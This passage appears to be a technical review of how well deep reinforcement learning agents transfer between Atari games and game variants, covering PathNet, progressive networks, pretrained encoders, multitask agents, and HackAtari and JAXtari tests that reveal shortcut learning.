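Networks without such a deliberate split transfer much less reliably. Spector and Belongie describe an early attempt to copy the first layers of a DQN from one Atari game to another. Copying often helped, but it slowed learning between Demon Attack and Space Invaders, a pair the researchers had expected to work. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) also found that the benefit varied widely and could depend on the direction of transfer. Retraining the copied layers generally worked better than freezing them.

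Their experiments also give a reason for the variation. They kept some layers of a trained network and retrained the rest, to separate the data needed to learn to interpret the screen from the data needed to learn what to do. Depending on the game, learning to interpret the screen took anywhere from almost none of the data to most of it. In a game where visual features take little data to learn, copying even a perfect set of them can save little.

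Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, ran the largest test of this kind. They took networks trained on one of ten Atari games, replaced the output layer and continued training all the weights on another game. Their measure compares the areas under the learning curves:

$$r=\frac{\text{area with transfer}-\text{area from scratch}}{\text{area from scratch}}$$

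A positive r normally means that the earlier training helped. With DQV, a relative of DQN, r was negative for 62 of the 90 pairs of games. Earlier training on any of the other games helped with Fishing Derby and hurt with Pong. A network first trained on Boxing learned Fishing Derby better than one trained from scratch (r = 0.55), but training first on Fishing Derby hurt learning on Boxing (r = −0.89). With another algorithm, DDQN, most transfers neither helped nor hurt much.

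Visual similarity was a poor predictor of transfer. Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, yet r was −0.99 for transfer from Ms. Pac-Man to Bank Heist and −0.09 in the other direction. A network that had learned one game still had to change most of what it did to play the other.

### Letting the network choose what to reuse

A designer can use training to select which parts of a network to keep, rather than choosing layers in advance. In *PathNet*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) divided each of four layers into ten modules and used only a few per layer at a time. An evolutionary search tried 64 routes through the modules, replacing worse routes with slightly altered copies of better ones. After the first game, the researchers froze the best route's weights, reset the others and restarted the search on a second game. The frozen modules still contributed to the output.

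Across 36 pairs of Atari games, PathNet's area under the learning curve averaged 1.33 times that of a network trained from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training a fixed route from its old weights, averaged 1.16 times. These ratios compare average scores during training, not the number of steps needed to reach a given score.

One pair, River Raid to Robotank, raises both averages a lot, with scores of 6.86 for PathNet and 4.75 for fine-tuning. Without it, the averages fall to 1.17 and 1.05. PathNet did worse than training from scratch on 11 of the 36 pairs, including all three transfers to Star Gunner, where it scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Fernando and colleagues also reported the best run from a search over settings, trying 243 for PathNet and 45 for the baselines, which gave PathNet more chances of a lucky run.

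In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) froze the trained network and added another network, called a column, for each new task. The new column starts with random weights, and each of its layers receives the outputs of the previous layer in both its own column and the frozen old one. Through training, the new column can reuse, recombine or ignore the old features. Learning a new task can't reduce performance on the old one because the old weights don't change, but the network grows with every task.

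The tests covered altered versions of Pong, pairs of different Atari games, and three-dimensional mazes. The table shows the mean area under the learning curve as a percentage of that of a network trained from scratch, with the median in brackets.

| Method | Pong variants | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Retrain the whole old network | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
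| New column beside the old network | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
| New column beside a random, frozen network | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |

The last row is a control, because a random network has no knowledge to transfer. On the Pong variants, the random network still beat training from scratch by 34%, so some of the progressive network's gain there comes from its larger structure. In the mazes, the mean was 491 but the median was 115, so a few pairs produced most of the gain. On Atari, one extra column did about as well as retraining the whole network. All these figures average the best three of 25 runs.

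### When old features help and when they hurt

Retraining only the output layer was harmful in all of Rusu and colleagues' tests, although it is standard practice in image recognition. Spector and Belongie had done the reverse, retraining the input layers and freezing the rest. This worked because a change of colours affects the input layers but not the strategy the agent needs. An output layer can't compensate when the features it receives no longer pick out the ball.

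Rusu and colleagues measured which old layers the new column relied on and found that this depended on how Pong had changed, so no single choice of frozen layers would have suited all three variants. When the screen was mirrored left to right, the column reused both convolutional layers and relearned most of the fully connected layer, since the paddle and ball were in different places. When the picture was smaller and shifted, it kept the first layer and learned new features in the second. When the screen had visual noise, it relearned some of the first layer too.

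Transfer between different Atari games worked best when the new column combined old visual features with new ones, and worst when it relied entirely on the old ones. Rusu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training with the old features may quickly reach a mediocre solution that is hard to improve. Or the old features may be just good enough for a passable policy, so the agent stops exploring before it finds a better one.

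Reusing frozen layers helps most when they compute something the variant still needs and the trainable layers can learn everything that changed. It tends to hurt when the frozen layers discard information the new task requires or bias the agent towards behaviour that no longer earns reward.

### Visual features from outside the game

An agent can also start with features learned from large collections of ordinary images. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tests frozen image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 in two agents with world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The agents trained for 3 to 5 million steps on ten tasks, including walking, stacking cubes and collecting objects in a room. In most cases, an image encoder trained from scratch needed no more data than the pretrained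 ones. Even encoders pretrained on images from the same tasks gave no advantage.

Earlier studies found that pretrained features save data for agents without a world model. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a world model needs different features, above all ones that help it predict rewards. Image networks don't learn about rewards during pretraining, so their features may leave out what separates a good state from a bad one. In a pendulum-balancing test, agents with larger errors in predicting reward tended to have lower task scores (a correlation of −0.66). Errors in predicting the next state were much more weakly correlated with the scores (−0.22).

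The pretrained features also failed to help when the agents met new colours, sizes and positions. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) argue in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this test was too mild, because colours and positions had already varied during training. They changed aspects of the scene that had stayed constant in training, such as the texture of a table or the weather on a road.

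| Encoder in DreamerV3 | Loss with a new table texture | Loss driving in fog, rain and darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 106% | 87% |
| Most robust pretrained version | 28% | 33% |

A loss above 100% means that the agent did worse than random play. DINOv2 was the most robust version in both tasks, with its last layers retrained for the table task and all its layers frozen for driving. Retraining the whole image network removed most of this robustness. A network that can adjust all its layers can come to depend on the grain of one particular table.

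Jones and colleagues still found no significant gain in learning speed, whether they froze the pretrained layers or retrained them. They attribute this to the convolutional encoder's architectural prior. Locality and translation equivariance let it learn useful features quickly from scratch, while the pretrained networks were transformers, which lack those assumptions. In these experiments, pretraining improved robustness to unfamiliar scenes but did not reduce the number of environment steps needed. With three runs per version, a moderate reduction could have gone unnoticed.

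### One network for many tasks

Training on many tasks at once might produce features that suit the next task better than features learned from a single game, but the tasks can also interfere with each other because they share weights. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one agent trained on 26 Atari games with 26 agents of a related design, each trained on a single game. The shared agent had a higher mean human-normalised score but a lower median, so the benefit was concentrated in some of the games.

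*TD-MPC2* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that pretraining a world model on many control tasks speeds up learning on new ones. After 20,000 steps on the new tasks, which is still very early in training, the pretrained model scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch.

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) studied, on a larger scale, what makes features transferable. Their agent, MR.Q, has an encoder that learns to predict its own next output, the next reward and whether the episode will end. MR.Q uses these predictions only to shape its features, while the comparison agent, Newt, learns a world model and plans with it.

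Both agents trained on 200 tasks for 10 million steps in total, about 50,000 per task. They then continued training on each of 28 new tasks separately.

| Steps on the new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

These are average normalised scores. MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. The low starting scores show that very little transferred without further training, even from 200 tasks.

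Some of MR.Q's success in multitask training comes from its predictions. Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the policy and value networks the raw sensor readings and the task instruction directly. Performance fell in three of four groups of tasks and stayed about the same in the fourth. More units in the value network went dormant, and the features became much less varied. In one group, the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 89 to 21. The stripped-down agent still matched or beat Newt in all four groups, so good results did not require planning with a shared world model.

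The main transfer test compares two pretrained agents and includes none trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how many steps pretraining saved. The 10 million steps of pretraining come to about 357,000 for each of the 28 new tasks, and fine-tuning adds another 200,000 per task. Pretraining a shared network for these 28 tasks alone would save data only if an agent trained from scratch needed more than about 557,000 steps per task to reach the same score.

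## Transfer tests that change a game without retraining

Retraining an agent on a variant of a game lets it correct what it got wrong in the original. If its weights stay frozen, its score on the variant depends only on what it had already learned. In such zero-shot tests, relational agents did well on longer Box-World puzzles, and some body-based policies could control robots with unfamiliar limbs. Most of those variants were at least as hard as the training task. Other researchers make the game easier to test whether an agent learned the game or only a habit that happened to work in it.

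### Why an easier game is informative

An agent that fails at a harder variant of a game may lack the skill for it. If the variant is easier, difficulty can't explain the failure, and a likely cause is shortcut learning, in which the agent relies on a superficial pattern that goes along with success in training but doesn't cause it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. They learn this shortcut even though CoinRun generates new levels automatically.

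Even on an easy variant, an agent may fail for other reasons. The screen may look unlike anything in training, or the change may have removed whatever used to earn the agent its reward. Two checks help separate these cases. Training a new agent on the variant shows whether that kind of agent can learn it, and having people play both versions shows whether the variant is easier for them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

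Agents can do well in Pong by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball is above 0.99. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut using SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A program lists the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Skiing, one question is whether the horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

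The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable cue. To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a network's choice, had not revealed this dependence because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

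When the researchers removed the opponent from the object list, the resulting SCoBots could play with or without a visible opponent. This is unusually strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers identified the rule the agent used, showed that the agent failed when the cue disappeared, and found a repair that worked. It also shows that an object-based agent can learn the same shortcut as a pixel-based one. The repair depended on a person knowing which object to leave out.

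### Learning rules of cause and effect

An agent that learns what causes a reward should depend less on cues that merely accompany it. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early agent of this kind. It describes a scene as a list of entities with yes-or-no attributes, such as being part of a brick or being at a certain position. A schema is a small rule that predicts one attribute or reward at the next step from a few current conditions, sometimes including the agent's action. Like a convolution, each rule is local, involving only an entity and its close neighbours, and is reused everywhere on the screen.

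If x_i is 1 when condition i holds and 0 otherwise, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\operatorname{OR}_k\left(\operatorname{AND}_{i\in C_k}x_i\right)$$

where C_k is the set of conditions in rule k. The event should happen if all the conditions of at least one rule hold. Training looks for rules that make few errors and contain few conditions. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so the program adds one rule at a time and accepts only rules that never predict the event when it didn't happen.

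Suppose the agent has seen these four cases in Breakout:

| Ball touches the object | Object is a brick | Ball moves left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

The program starts from the first case. "Touches" alone would wrongly predict a reward in the third case, and "brick" alone would do so in the fourth, so the rule needs both. The program leaves out the ball's direction because the rule doesn't need it. The same rule explains the second case; otherwise, the program would have looked for another rule to cover it.

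To plan, the agent first runs its rules forward to see which rewards look reachable. It picks the earliest one and works backward. It looks for a rule that would produce the reward, then for earlier events and actions that would satisfy the rule's conditions. If it can't trace a complete chain back to the present, it tries another reward. It also searches for ways to avoid penalties. Because it has no separate policy to relearn, the agent can make new plans from its rules as soon as the layout changes.

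Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C on variants of Breakout that mostly changed the layout and kept the rules. One version of A3C received only the image, while the other also received information about the objects as 34 extra image channels. These are mean scores without retraining:

| Variant | A3C, image | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
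| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear at random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network didn't have to find objects in the image because it received a complete list of entities. A3C received similar information through the extra channels and still did much worse, so access to the objects can't explain the whole difference.

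Training and scoring also differed. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game, and the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. The A3C scores average the best two of five runs, while the Schema Network scores average all five. Both differences favour A3C. But 200,000 frames is very little for a deep agent, and the paper gives no A3C score on standard Breakout, so some of A3C's low scores may come from not having learned the original game well.

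Another test avoids this problem. The researchers trained both methods until they stopped improving. In the training game, six colours of brick gave a point and two took one away. For the test, the researchers put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network scored 5.8 (standard deviation 4.3), against 1.6 (standard deviation 6.4) for A3C with object information. The difference is in the same direction but smaller.

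These results support learning reusable rules when the variant keeps the original game's rules. If the rules changed, some schemas would make wrong predictions. The method also assumed that the game was deterministic and that the entity list had no errors.

### Changing Atari games through their memory

HackAtari modifies Atari games by changing values in memory while a game runs, because the games' source code isn't public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. In Pong, the program compares the ball's position in successive frames to tell which way it is moving. While the ball moves towards the agent, the program keeps restoring the opponent's previous position, so the opponent stands still.

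The first version had 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on some of them and trained new agents directly on the variations. The agents trained for 10 million frames with three seeds.

| Variation | Original game | Variation, without retraining | Variation, new agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, agent can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
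| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, cars all move at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, the new agents did about as well on the variation as the original agents had on the original game. PPO could therefore learn these variations, and the original agents' low scores without retraining come from what they had learned.

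In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captured young. People found the game much easier without monkeys and coconuts, and their average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. PPO scored zero even when it trained on this version. In the original game, an agent can earn more by punching monkeys than by finishing the climb. Removing the monkeys removes those rewards, and random exploration rarely reaches the top, so a version that is easier for people who understand the goal can be harder for an agent that has to discover it. If an agent trained on the original game scores zero here, that is therefore weak evidence that it relied on a shortcut, since it had learned what its reward encouraged.

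### People and agents on the same variations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. It tested six deep agents on 17 of the games after they had trained on the original versions for 200 million frames. The agents included DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to train on many machines at once.

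The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 games, with one variation of each. Of the 160 people who finished, they excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. That left 128 people, or eight or nine per game, though one passage in the paper gives 134 instead of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

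To compare the two versions, the researchers subtract the score of random play from each. If S is the player's score and R the score of random play, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(S_{\text{variation}}-R_{\text{variation}})-(S_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A value of −1 means that the agent has lost all of its advantage over random play. Subtracting the random-play score matters in Asterix, where changing the player's character raised that score from 219 to 2,063. Without the subtraction, an agent that had learned nothing would seem to have improved ninefold.

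People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other deep agents generally lost more. The raw scores show how different the results were (original → variation):

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
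| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, red player | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

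IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half in only nine games. The tenth game seems to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 on the variation.

The contrast is strongest in games such as Seaquest and Frostbite, where people did far better on the variation than any of the deep agents. In Boxing, the agents lost almost everything they had learned, but they still scored close to people, who were never good at the game. People's percentage gains can look large because many people started only slightly above random play. In Space Invaders, their average rose from 238 to 287 points, which counts as a gain of 61%. People improved in 13 games, but in seven of these the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap, so the evidence of improvement in each of those seven is weak.

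The comparison also gave people some advantages. They always played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during the 15 minutes. For Freeway, an instruction screen told them that all the cars had stopped. The agents got no warning and couldn't keep learning. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people adapt instantly than that most of these variations are no harder for them. It does make difficulty an unlikely reason for the agents' failures.

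### Changes of appearance and changes of play

The same study tested PPO agents with object-based inputs. The table compares the full screen with the object masks and the plain white binary masks of Blüml and colleagues.

| Change | Full screen | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Appearance* | | | |
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
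| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| *Play* | | | |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars from the start | 1,062 → 0 | 781 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |

The mask agents trained for 40 million frames and the full-screen agent for 200 million, so the changes within each column are more informative than the differences between columns.

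Binary masks protect an agent from new colours because they remove colour. Object masks keep colour, which probably explains why the agent that used them lost more than half its score in Breakout. This robustness comes from leaving information out and doesn't require the agent to understand the game better.

Both mask agents failed in most cases when the gameplay changed. For example, when the cars stop, a mask still shows where they are, but the agent has only learned how to respond to moving cars. Pong is a partial exception, with a drop of only six or seven points. Object-based agents don't have to fail this badly, since the object-relative agent of Derstroff and colleagues lost just 4% on altered games. That agent was tested on a different set of games, however, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

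### Architecture or training

SCoBots had the smallest loss in the 2025 study, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. One plausible reason is that they receive distances between objects. Derstroff and colleagues found a large benefit from relative positions when they changed only the coordinates. But SCoBots also use a small decision tree, and a person can remove objects or relations that seem irrelevant. The study didn't test these features separately. The tree alone probably doesn't explain the result, because decision trees without human guidance collapsed as completely as the deep networks in earlier Pong experiments by Delfosse and colleagues.

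IMPALA also stood out because its average score across the variations stayed above that of expert human players, even though its score dropped sharply in many games. An agent that starts far above the expert can lose much of its score and still remain ahead. In Space Invaders, for example, IMPALA lost over a quarter of its score and still had about five times the expert reference score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* offers two explanations for IMPALA's result, but no experiment tests them separately. One is IMPALA's larger and more complex convolutional network. The other is its training method, which collects experience in parallel, corrects for experience gathered by slightly older policies and updates the policy more smoothly.

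The paper describes PPO's network inconsistently, which makes the first explanation harder to judge. According to the main text, every deep agent except IMPALA used DQN's simpler network, but according to an appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, PPO's large performance losses suggest that the network alone isn't enough to protect an agent from the game changes. Training IMPALA and PPO with each network would settle the question.

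### Rebuilding the games from scratch

HackAtari can change only what a game stores in RAM. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by reimplementing more than 45 Atari games. Researchers can then move Kangaroo's ladders, which the original game doesn't store in RAM, or turn bonuses into penalties.

They trained pixel-based PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games for 10 million steps, with three seeds, and tested them on variations without retraining. Scores fell in most cases. In several games, the agent failed when the objects were redrawn, even though the gameplay was unchanged. Because these games run on new code, the earlier failures are unlikely to be a side effect of editing memory. But the Pong, HackAtari and JAXtari studies come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so this isn't an independent replication.

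Delfosse and colleagues also warn that not every change makes a meaningful test. They recommend reporting changes to the goal, the difficulty or the best policy separately from changes of appearance. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that chase the player from the start, and people's scores also fell slightly, so an agent's failure there may partly reflect a harder game.

A PPO agent can complete 100 million steps in the new versions in under an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers could therefore vary colours and rules throughout training, which would make many shortcuts unreliable. Delfosse and colleagues propose this remedy but haven't yet tested it.
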